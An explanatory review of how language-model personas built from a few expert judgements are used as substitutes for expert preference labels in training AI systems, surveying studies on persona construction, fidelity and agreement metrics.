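# Language-model personas as substitutes for expert feedback in training AI systems

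## What is a simulated expert, and why would anyone train on one?

A simulated expert is a language model that judges an AI system's answers as a particular expert, or kind of expert, would. Developers use simulated experts when they need more judgements than qualified people have time to give. Suppose a company is building a counselling assistant, and two therapists have compared 200 pairs of replies and marked the better one in each. The company wants 30,000 such comparisons, which is an ordinary number. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) puts the typical need at tens of thousands of human labels or more. So the company gives a language model the therapists' 200 judgements and asks it to label the rest.

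A *persona* is whatever the developer supplies to make the model answer as one of the therapists would: a description of her, examples of her past choices, her reasons for them, or extra training that alters the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, treats AI feedback in general as replacing the probability that a human rater prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI system does. It therefore matters how closely the AI's choices match the human's, and how any differences affect the system trained on them.

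### How preference training works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the training loop that developers still use in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Working with simulated robots and Atari games, they wanted behaviour that a person can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip. Good counselling is similar, because a therapist may know which of two replies she would rather a client read without having a rule for it.

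Suppose a user writes that she has barely slept since her separation and has stopped answering her sister's calls. The assistant writes two replies. In reply A, it asks how she is getting through the nights and whether she has thought of harming herself. In reply B, it lists seven tips for better sleep. The therapist prefers A. The user's prompt, the two replies and the therapist's choice make up one preference pair.

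The developer next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Usually this is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the therapists' choices as well as they can, and the link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

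Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the therapist picks A is 73%. A difference of 3 would raise it to 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Only the difference between scores matters, since adding ten points to every reply would leave all the predictions unchanged. For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the therapist's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that agrees.

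The last step trains the policy, the model that will talk to users. The policy writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that score well. No therapist reads these replies, so the therapists' judgement reaches the assistant only through the labels. A label enters the calculation in the same way whether it came from a therapist, a passer-by or a language model.

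One round of labels is also rarely enough. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write in different patterns. Meta collected human preferences for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Therapists who gave up several evenings for the first version of the assistant may not do it again for the fourth, but a simulated expert is available whenever there are new replies to compare.

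### Why experts are the bottleneck

Christiano and colleagues designed their method for non-experts. Their contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so 30,000 comparisons would take about 40 hours at most. Therapists cannot work that fast, because they have to read the exchange and weigh two replies. If that takes five minutes, 30,000 comparisons would take 2,500 hours.

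The cost of those hours depends on whom the company hires. Mercor, a firm that places specialists with AI laboratories, has advertised for psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to help assess chatbots' replies to adolescents. The rate in its *Child & Adolescent Mental Health Clinical Advisor* listing is $80 to $150 an hour, for 10 to 15 hours a week. At that rate, the counselling company would pay between $200,000 and $375,000 for one opinion on each pair, and two clinicians each working 15 hours a week would need about 83 weeks to finish.

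Advertised pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally for the four weeks to 4 December 2026, shows median rates that range across platforms from $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys as much as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Yet a repost of Mercor's *Licensed Psychologist / Clinical Psychologist / Researcher* offers $38 an hour for comparing two AI outputs, choosing the better one and explaining the choice in writing, which is very close to what the counselling company needs. Workers may also earn less than the advertised rate. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes contract terms that let one platform delay or suspend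 payment during an investigation, and lawsuits in which workers accuse Mercor and its competitor Scale AI of underpaying them.

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (2026), by Hadas Gold of CNN, cites an estimate from an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, that the market is worth at least $17 billion. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put its annualised revenue at $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth* (2026). That revenue includes contractors' pay, which is 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

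Many of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Foody, who heads Mercor, says that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as the company can deliver, a claim repeated in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, but Foody has an interest in saying so while raising money. The market estimate also covers much more than preference labels, since experts write test problems and marking criteria too. Lambert's account is better evidence of scarcity because it comes from a buyer. Lambert reports that data vendors are short of people and put their large customers first, and that a laboratory that wants labels in mathematics or coding has to book weeks ahead. A language model can provide labels without that wait, at a small fraction of the cost of a person's.

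### Four kinds of simulated rater

Discussions of AI feedback run together at least four arrangements, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The simplest substitute for expert feedback is an LLM judge with no persona. The developer shows a language model two replies and asks which is better, perhaps including the written instructions a human rater would get. The judgement doesn't represent any particular person, and the developer tests it by measuring how well it agrees with the human labels they would otherwise have bought.

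A demographic persona adds a description of a group, so that the model answers as, for example, a 60-year-old woman from rural Spain. This makes sense for predicting opinions, where no single answer is correct and the aim is to reproduce the spread of views within the group. It might help the counselling company predict whether older users would find a reply patronising, but it would be a poor guide to whether the reply is clinically sound.

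A professional persona, such as "an experienced cardiologist" or "an experienced family therapist", gives the model a loose standard to meet. Therapists of different schools can disagree about the same reply, so the developer has to decide whether the model should match any one of them or the majority verdict of a panel, known as a consensus label. The model can rely only on its general training, which includes a great deal of text by and about therapists but doesn't specify which therapist the developer had in mind.

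The last arrangement is a simulation of one named individual, based on that person's own judgements. The counselling company would make two, one for each therapist. Each model has an exact target, which is to choose the reply its therapist would choose from a pair it has not seen her judge. Fidelity is the share of such pairs on which the model and the therapist agree, and the natural benchmark is how often she agrees with herself when she judges the same pair again. High fidelity does not mean the choices are right, because a faithful simulation of a poor therapist reproduces her poor judgement.

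Lambert advises that developers generally do not need to train their own judge, because the leading models already do the job well, unless the task involves substantial private information missing from the public internet. That exception separates the professional persona from the individual one. Published text describes how cardiologists tend to reason, but the company can infer what one particular therapist thinks of reply A only from her share of the 200 judgements.

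Different proposals to replace people with language models rely on different kinds of persona. Replacing survey respondents relies on demographic personas, replacing a clinical panel with a prompt that names a profession relies on professional personas, and the counselling company's plan relies on individual personas. The two best-known results in the field, however, are about the judge with no persona.

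### Where the idea came from

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful outputs. They wrote a list of about ten principles in plain language and called it a constitution. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to these principles, and the team trained it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a language model compared pairs of replies to harmful prompts and picked the reply in each pair that better fitted a given principle. These choices became the preference data for harmlessness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

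The team still used human labels for helpfulness, and trained a single reward model on the mix of human and AI labels. A constitution also differs from a persona because it sets out rules without making any particular person's reading of them the standard.

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two sources of labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one set of policies on human preferences and another on preferences from Google's PaLM 2 model. (RLHF and RLAIF stand for reinforcement learning from human and from AI feedback.) To get each label, they showed PaLM 2 both answers and read the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". They repeated this with the answers reversed and averaged the results, because the model's preference depended partly on which answer came first.

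Human evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to those of a baseline without preference training 71% of the time. They preferred summaries from the policy trained on human labels to the baseline's 73% of the time, and the difference between the two policies was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% for the AI-trained policy and 64% for the human-trained one. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. They rated 88% of the AI-trained policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the human-trained policy's.

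This is good evidence that a language model can replace ordinary raters on ordinary tasks. But judging a summary of a Reddit post requires no professional expertise, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can replace experts, whose labels are valuable because most people would get the answer wrong.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) had already objected to treating raters as interchangeable. They argued that a rater's reliability depends on both the rater and the subject of the comparison, so a training system should choose whom to ask. They put this into the Bradley-Terry formula by multiplying the difference in scores by a reliability term, β. When the scores differ by 1, a rater with a β of 3 picks the better option 95% of the time, while a rater with a β of 0 picks at random. A therapist who specialises in bereavement might have a high β for grieving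 clients and a low one for adolescents with eating disorders.

They tested the idea on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and making a figure walk, with four artificial raters. Sending each comparison to the most reliable rater, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the first task and from 259 to 890 on the second. The pole-balancing results came from only five runs and varied widely. The bigger limitation is that the system was given every rater's β in advance. As they acknowledge, nobody knows this value for real people.

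Their analysis also includes comparisons that fall outside every rater's competence, which are a problem for the counselling company. Its 30,000 pairs probably include many that neither therapist would feel able to judge. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, and dropped those cases from the data. A simulated expert will output a preference even in such cases unless the developer gives it a way to abstain.

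### What developers do now

The amount of AI feedback used to train the leading models is not public. Lambert, writing in September 2026, reports that AI-generated text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers that models imitate early in training. Lambert also reports that academic studies find AI and human preference labels perform comparably, yet leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. Lambert cites no figures for that attitude and says the reasons for it remain unstudied. One possible reason is a rule of thumb in Lambert's book that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. Buying more labels can average out noise, but it does not remove bias if the labels come from the same judge. Lambert advises developers to begin with AI feedback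 and expect to add human feedback as the operation grows.

The vendors' pages are consistent with this continuing demand. Scale AI's marketing page *The human experts behind frontier AI* lists ranking models' answers by preference among the jobs its finance specialists do. Experts now also spend much of their time on rubrics, which are written criteria for marking an answer. Gold describes Mercor's specialists consulting colleagues to write rubrics and then grading answers against them. In the adolescent mental-health project, Mercor wants clinicians to help write the rubrics and to review only a subset of the AI-generated conversations, so that their judgements can calibrate an automated evaluator. The client is building a benchmark, not training a model, but the counselling company has the same division of labour in mind for its two therapists.

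## How is a persona built from a few expert judgements?

The counselling company has about 100 labelled pairs from each therapist. It can also ask her for her professional background, the criteria she applies, her reasons for particular choices, things she has written, or an interview. The easiest way to give the model this information is to put it in the prompt, often with some of her past judgements as worked examples (in-context examples). The company can also have a model condense her judgements into a written description, change the model's weights, or fit a few numbers to represent her taste. Most studies vary either the information or the method and hold the other fixed, so their results are hard to compare.

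### What backgrounds, writings and interviews add

An expert's professional background is the easiest information to collect, but it describes a type of person rather than an individual. The closest evidence comes from attempts to simulate survey respondents. According to the literature review in *Necessary for What?* (2026), demographic facts explain little of the variation between individuals. A person's earlier answers predict their later ones better, and adding a demographic description to those answers helps only slightly. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives an example from a health survey, in which the model couldn't distinguish a 67-year-old white woman who ate 800 kilocalories in a day from another with the same profile who ate 2,200. Similarly, if both of the company's therapists are family therapists with twelve years' experience, personas made from their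 CVs will simulate the same expert. Professional training probably shapes clinical judgement more than age shapes diet, so a background may be more useful here than in a survey, but these studies don't test that.

The therapist's past writing is more personal. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee and Perelli, 2026) built personas from public behavioural data and used them to predict how demographic groups would answer surveys. When the data came from a different domain, the personas rarely predicted better than basic demographics. Personas built from answers to the same kind of survey predicted answers to unseen questions better the more past answers they included. A therapist's journal articles also come from a different domain, since writing about theory and technique differs from choosing between two chatbot replies. But Lee and Perelli attribute their poor results mainly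 to a mismatch between the people who produced the data and the groups being predicted, and there is no such mismatch when the therapist wrote the articles.

In earlier work, models given two-hour interviews with people reproduced their survey answers at a large fraction of the rate at which those people gave the same answers when asked again. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested predictions of something closer to expert judgement. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions on psychological themes and a few follow-ups. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas that required trading one value or obligation against another, and GPT-5 predicted their answers from the transcripts.

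GPT-5 matched 40.0% of the answers when given the full transcript and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Giving everyone the most common answer among the other participants matched 40.7%. The interviews did contain information about the participants, since the follow-up questions raised the model's success at guessing their personality type from 33% to 54%. But a second model audited the wrong predictions and found that in 85% of them, nothing in the transcript favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules they use to decide. The participants were not experts and the questions were about their lives in general, so it might work better to have a therapist talk through actual replies, which would amount to collecting her reasons for particular judgements.

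### Working out a persona from past choices

The therapist's labels are the most direct evidence of how she judges, but they don't include her reasons. She may have preferred reply A because it asked about self-harm, because it was short, or because she dislikes lists. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Whose Boat Does it Float?* that a language model can easily explain either choice. They asked models to describe a user who would prefer one answer in a pair, and then a user who would prefer the other. The best model's descriptions fitted the intended answer 91% of the time, and the rate differed by only six points between answers people had chosen and answers they had rejected. A model asked why the therapist chose A will therefore give a sensible reason whether or not it was hers.

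*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SynthesizeMe, that deals with this by testing the reasons. The method typically has 5 to 15 preference pairs per user and sets some of them aside for the test.

1. The model looks at a past pair without knowing which answer the user chose. It guesses the choice and gives a reason. If the guess is wrong, the method throws the reason away. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the pairs, and keeps the set of reasons that best helps the model predict the pairs set aside.
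2. The model reads the surviving reasons and the choices they explain, and writes a short persona. For the therapist this might be "puts risk assessment before advice and distrusts generic tips".
3. With the persona in the prompt, the model goes through the past pairs again. After ten more trials, the method keeps the group of worked examples that best predicts the pairs set aside.

The finished prompt contains the persona and the selected examples. Ryan and colleagues tested it on pairs from two public collections of chatbot conversations, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, after filtering for pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed. These are hard cases, so the accuracies are low. On Chatbot Arena, two sizes of Llama model matched the user's choice at these rates:

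| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Selected examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% |
| Written persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% |

All of the larger model's improvement came from the examples, and with the persona alone it did slightly worse than with neither. The smaller model benefited more from the persona. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the ranking within a column is uncertain. On PRISM, which has far more data, the larger model rose from 54.4% to 57.8% with examples alone and fell to 53.8% with the persona alone. The personas also reflected only loosely what PRISM users had said, in a sentence or two, that they wanted from a chatbot. A judge model matched the larger model's personas to the right user's statement 56% of the time, against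 46 to 47% for a random user's statement.

Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by almost 0.8 points with each additional preference pair, up to 15, the most that Ryan and colleagues tried. But an ordinary reward model without personalisation, trained on thousands of comparisons from the same platform, reached 71.5%. If the company could get thousands of comparisons of counselling replies from competent people, they would probably improve its labels more than any persona built from a dozen.

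Using a single written persona also assumes that someone wants the same things in every situation. A therapist might insist on directness when a client mentions self-harm and on patience when a client is grieving. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes a new persona for each prompt, turns it into weighted criteria and scores the answers against them. When one user asked for music recommendations, the model gave creativity and depth a weight of 10 out of 100. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it dropped that criterion and gave openness to philosophical discussion a weight of 15.

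P-GenRM learns to do this in three stages. It first learns to imitate scoring analyses written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards both correct predictions and analyses that cover the user's known preferences, and the final stage trains the model on harder cases. With three past pairs per user, the 8B version matched 72.7% of choices on Chatbot Arena, compared with 69.8% for a trained reward model that used SynthesizeMe prompts. With one pair it matched 59.8%, and a fourth pair brought no improvement. Averaging many scoring attempts with scores based on similar users' preferences raised the result to 75.9%, but the similar users' scores alone gave 66.9%. The method also needs training data from many other users, whereas the company has two therapists.

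### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do without a written persona. They assume that people care about many of the same qualities in an answer but weigh them differently. A reward model trained on many raters learns a set of numerical features, φ(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Person h then has a list of weights, w_h, and their score for the answer is the weighted sum of its features:

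r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩

Suppose one feature measures whether a reply contains a question about risk, another measures whether it contains practical advice, and the therapist's weights for them are 2 and 0.5. A reply with only the risk question (A) scores 2, and one with only the advice (B) scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference of 1.5 into an 82% chance that she prefers A. In practice the features have no names, and the therapist never has to put her criteria into words. To add a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights by ordinary logistic regression.

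With ten examples from each new person, this method predicted about 70% of choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. But the test used simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. A language model may be worse at detecting a preference about adverbs than a preference for gentle replies. In a second experiment, which used existing reward models in place of people, the method matched or beat the simpler alternatives in most cases. Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on the error that shrinks towards zero as raters are added, but not as each rater gives more examples. The company would therefore have to learn its features from a larger group of clinicians before fitting weights for its own two.

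A developer can also fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each expert's judgements, usually with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on two tasks in which four annotators judged pairs of sentences and explained each label. The prompts contained 50 of an annotator's examples, a written profile based on them, or both. Prompting gave limited and unstable results, while fine-tuning captured each annotator's habits better. Training the model further to prefer the target annotator's response over another annotator's equally valid response to the same item improved the results again.

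Chen and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell which of their four annotators had made a judgement. Given one label and explanation, it was right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Given the average of 50, it was right 96% of the time. This is a reason to expect a persona built on two or three choices to be fragile. However, their tests used small models, and the gains they stress are in reproducing an annotator's recognisable way of explaining, which matters less to the company than getting the right label. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) also reports that training on annotators' own explanations seemed to improve models of individuals, but it had so few annotators that it includes no significance tests.

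### What recorded reasons add

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of which information helps. The annotators were 32 trained members of an in-house team at the researchers' institution. They read conversations with a chatbot and judged which of two replies was more helpful or which was more harmless, with the option of choosing neither. Twenty-one annotators answered each question, including ten who answered both, and each gave 100 judgements per question, for a total of 4,200.

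While the annotators worked, the software logged their clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each reply and why they made their decision. A judgement took just under a minute on average, and the explanation took about five more minutes.

He and colleagues then used language models to predict each annotator's judgements in two rounds. In the first, the model received examples of cases in which the annotator had or hadn't expressed a preference, and predicted whether she would have one in the new case. If it predicted that she would, it then received examples of her choosing the first or the second reply, and predicted which she would choose. The separate first round matters because people often have no preference. When judging harmlessness, the annotators chose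 neither reply 44% of the time, while the same models without examples did so in at most 2.3% of cases. PersonaJudge raised the models' rate to only between 10% and 20%.

The experiment crossed four kinds of information, four numbers of examples (one, two, four or eight) and four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier). That gave 64 settings, each tested on 60 judgements per annotator that the model had not seen. Averaged over the models and numbers of examples, fidelity was as follows:

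| Information with each example | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Label and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Label, log and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Label and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Reasons gave the highest average fidelity on both questions, although their advantage over labels alone was statistically significant only for helpfulness. Adding the logs lowered fidelity, even when reasons were included. He and colleagues suggest that a raw list of clicks reveals little about what someone was thinking, and that a summary, such as the time spent on each reply, might be more useful. Using more examples raised average fidelity on harmlessness from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight, but on helpfulness fidelity stopped rising at four.

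He and colleagues recommend using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons. This setting matched 58.1% of harmlessness judgements and 55.8% of helpfulness judgements, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model without examples. Both gains were significant when tested on their own. But this was one of 64 settings scored on the same cases. After correcting for that many comparisons, He and colleagues found a significant gain on harmlessness in only three settings and on helpfulness in none. The average gain across all settings was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 points on helpfulness.

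Some of the improvement did come from knowing the individual. When He and colleagues replaced an annotator's examples with another annotator's, fidelity fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. They also tested cases in which the annotator disagreed with the consensus label, so a model that predicted the consensus would always be wrong. PersonaJudge matched the annotator in 36 to 37% of these cases, slightly above the 33% or so expected from picking one of the three options at random. Stronger evidence comes from the cases in this group where the model departed from the consensus. There it picked the annotator's answer 62 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

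On average, PersonaJudge did about as well as a much simpler rule, which predicts that each annotator will always give her own most frequent answer. The method was 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The company couldn't use the rule, because a simulated therapist who always answers "neither" produces no preference pairs. But the comparison shows that the examples gave the model little information about her beyond her usual answers. This may be partly because the first-round examples were balanced wherever possible between cases with and without a preference, so they didn't reflect how often she really has one.

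A therapist would need more than eight hours to explain all 100 of her judgements but about 40 minutes to explain eight, which is manageable for the company. He and his colleagues drew their examples at random and only once per setting, so they can't tell how much it matters which eight she explains.

### When stated criteria made the model worse

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested similar information on people with professional expertise and got a less encouraging result. Three researchers in language technology and six people from the IT industry had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, rating each on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B give the same scores as each expert, counting only exact matches.

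Lin and colleagues compared four approaches. In the first three, the model scored the proposals with no examples, with a few of the expert's scored examples in the prompt, or after LoRA fine-tuning on the expert's scores. The fourth, model editing, makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights. Researchers developed it to correct single facts, such as the name of a country's president, without disturbing other information stored in the model. Lin and colleagues used it to insert an expert's way of scoring, using a few examples and a description of the expert's background.

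Lin and colleagues also varied the persona description. Each expert had filled in a questionnaire about their background and the criteria they used on each dimension, and had scored several sample proposals with short explanations. In one version of the editing experiment, the researchers added the criteria to the background, and in another they added both the criteria and the explanations. The last two columns below show the change in percentage points from editing with the background alone.

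| Expert | No examples | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Editing, background only | Criteria added | Criteria and explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
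| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 | −12.9 |

No method was best for every expert. On average, fine-tuning matched about 33% of an expert's scores, editing 29% and examples in the prompt 27%. Editing did best for five of the nine experts, but usually by a point or two, whereas fine-tuning matched expert D more than twice as often as editing did. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that editing is enough when an expert's scores are already close to the model's, and that larger differences call for fine-tuning. Expert I doesn't fit this very well, since the unaided model matched only 14% of that expert's scores and editing still did best.

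Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Some of these changes are tiny. Expert C's figures are consistent with a test set of 43 scores, in which the loss of 2.3 points would be a single score. But the losses for G and I are too large to dismiss as a difference of one score, and most of the other changes were also losses.

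Lin and colleagues found that a single edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%. The best result, 25.4%, came after six edits, and further edits brought no steady improvement. The average gain from a single edit ranged from 2.5 to 8 points, depending on which example they used.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Explanations from PersonaJudge's annotators helped the model, but those from most of Lin and colleagues' experts made it worse. The evidence is mixed on whether this is because reasons tied to a particular case are more useful than general criteria. A model can probably learn more about the next case from "I chose A because she mentioned not sleeping and nobody had asked about self-harm" than from "I value safety". The interview study also supports this explanation, since general information about people revealed their traits but failed to predict their decisions.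 However, Lin and colleagues' last condition included explanations of particular cases as well as criteria, and it was worse than the background alone for seven experts. That result makes it hard to maintain that case-specific reasons simply help and general criteria don't, but Lin and colleagues never tested the explanations without the criteria, so the experiment can't show which of the two did the damage.

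The timing may matter more. PersonaJudge's annotators explained the same judgements that the model later saw as examples, with a replay to remind them. Lin and colleagues' experts answered the questionnaire after the original scoring, and they may have changed their minds by then. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. The model may therefore be learning from scores and criteria that reflect slightly different views.

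The two studies also use the information differently. In a prompt, each reason appears beside the case it explains, and the model can compare both with the new case. Editing has to turn the same text into a change in the weights, using a technique designed for short facts, such as the name of a president, rather than a paragraph about how to assess innovativeness. Some evidence supports this explanation. In a preliminary test for P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model users' own statements of what they wanted from an AI system, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.2%. Users' numerical ratings of how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity raised it to 63.6%. With both, plus a persona inferred from past choices, it reached 66.2%. So stated criteria can help when a capable model reads them in a prompt, although the gains are small and "be respectful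 and truthful" is much easier to apply than a standard for judging business proposals.

*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence from a specialist task, in which models judged how well medical trials had been reported. Adding explanations to the examples in the prompt made the models more accurate. With one example, an explanation written by a person worked better than one generated by a model. Five examples with generated explanations worked best of all, so having more examples partly made up for weaker explanations. The researchers asked the models for the correct assessment, not to imitate a particular assessor.

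Llama 3.1 8B is also far smaller than the models in PersonaJudge, and may have been worse at applying a page of criteria. However, smaller models do not always gain less from descriptions. In SynthesizeMe, the 8B model made better use of a written persona than the 70B model did. The tasks also differed, since choosing between two chatbot replies is easier than reproducing an exact score for a product's competitive advantage.

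An experiment could separate these explanations by collecting both criteria and case-by-case reasons from one group of experts as they judge, then giving each kind of information to the same model through prompting, fine-tuning and editing. Neither study did this. He and colleagues used only prompts, and Lin and colleagues varied the descriptions only for editing. So far, the method and the timing look like better explanations than the difference between cases and criteria. The company would do well to record a therapist's reasons while she judges and put them in the prompt next to the pairs they explain.

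Lin and colleagues also suggest that much of expert judgement may be tacit, meaning that experts can exercise it without being able to put it into words. A therapist may sense that a reply will make a client withdraw, but offer textbook criteria when asked for her own. Her stated rules would then mislead a model even if she gave them honestly and on the same day. This is plausible and would help explain why examples helped the larger model in SynthesizeMe more than written personas did. But Lin and colleagues offer it as one possible explanation alongside the delay, and their experiment cannot separate the two.

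Lin and colleagues' other evidence for the idea is weaker than it looks. Editing matched the experts fairly well on technical validity, market size and specificity (33 to 36%), and very badly on competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness (under 10%). They argue that the first three can be judged from the text of the proposal, while the others depend on outside knowledge and personal values. Yet when they introduce the dimensions, they list market size among those that often need outside knowledge. PersonaJudge is also evidence against a strong version of the idea, because its annotators put something useful into words. However, they were judging everyday chatbot replies, and a therapist's judgements may be harder to explain.

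## How closely do personas agree with the experts they model?

The counselling company can measure how closely its simulated therapists match the real ones by testing them on judgements it has held back. Suppose one persona matches 80% of its therapist's judgements. Depending on the task, that could be about as good as a simulation gets or worse than having no simulation.

### What an agreement figure means

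On the first task, the therapist picks the better of two replies. The software shuffles their order, so always picking the first reply would match her choice about half the time. When she judges the same pairs again a month later, she repeats 84% of her choices. A persona that matches 80% of her choices agrees with her far more often than guessing would, and almost as often as she agrees with herself.

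On the second task, she reads single replies and flags any that could endanger a client. She and the persona each flag 10 in every 100. If they agree on 80 of those 100, the persona has missed all 10 replies that she flagged and has flagged 10 others that she passed. A rule that passed every reply would have agreed with her on 90.

| | Picking the better reply | Flagging dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|
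| Persona's agreement with the therapist | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement from always giving the commonest answer | 50% | 90% |
| Therapist's agreement with herself | 84% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual mix of answers:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the first task, p_e is 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.60. On the second, each rater passes 90% of replies, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the persona's observed agreement is slightly lower than that.

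Medical studies often use macro-F1 instead. For flagged replies, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of replies that both the persona and the therapist flagged, FP is the number that only the persona flagged, and FN is the number that only the therapist flagged. The same calculation for passed replies gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses macro-F1 because ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

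The therapist's agreement with herself is a benchmark that a model could exceed. If she departs from her settled preference at random in 9% of cases, two of her own sessions would agree about 84% of the time, because either could contain a slip. A model that had learned her settled preference perfectly would match 91% of her labels, because only her labels would contain slips.

Researchers often report a persona's fidelity as a fraction of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers, which can make a model look better than it is. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset for building "digital twins", personas of individual survey respondents based on their earlier answers. Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini reached an accuracy of about 0.72, which is 0.88 of the human figure. But the measure gives credit for near misses. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025)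 reports later studies of the same people, in which random answers scored 0.629 on a similar measure. That would be about 0.77 of the same human figure.

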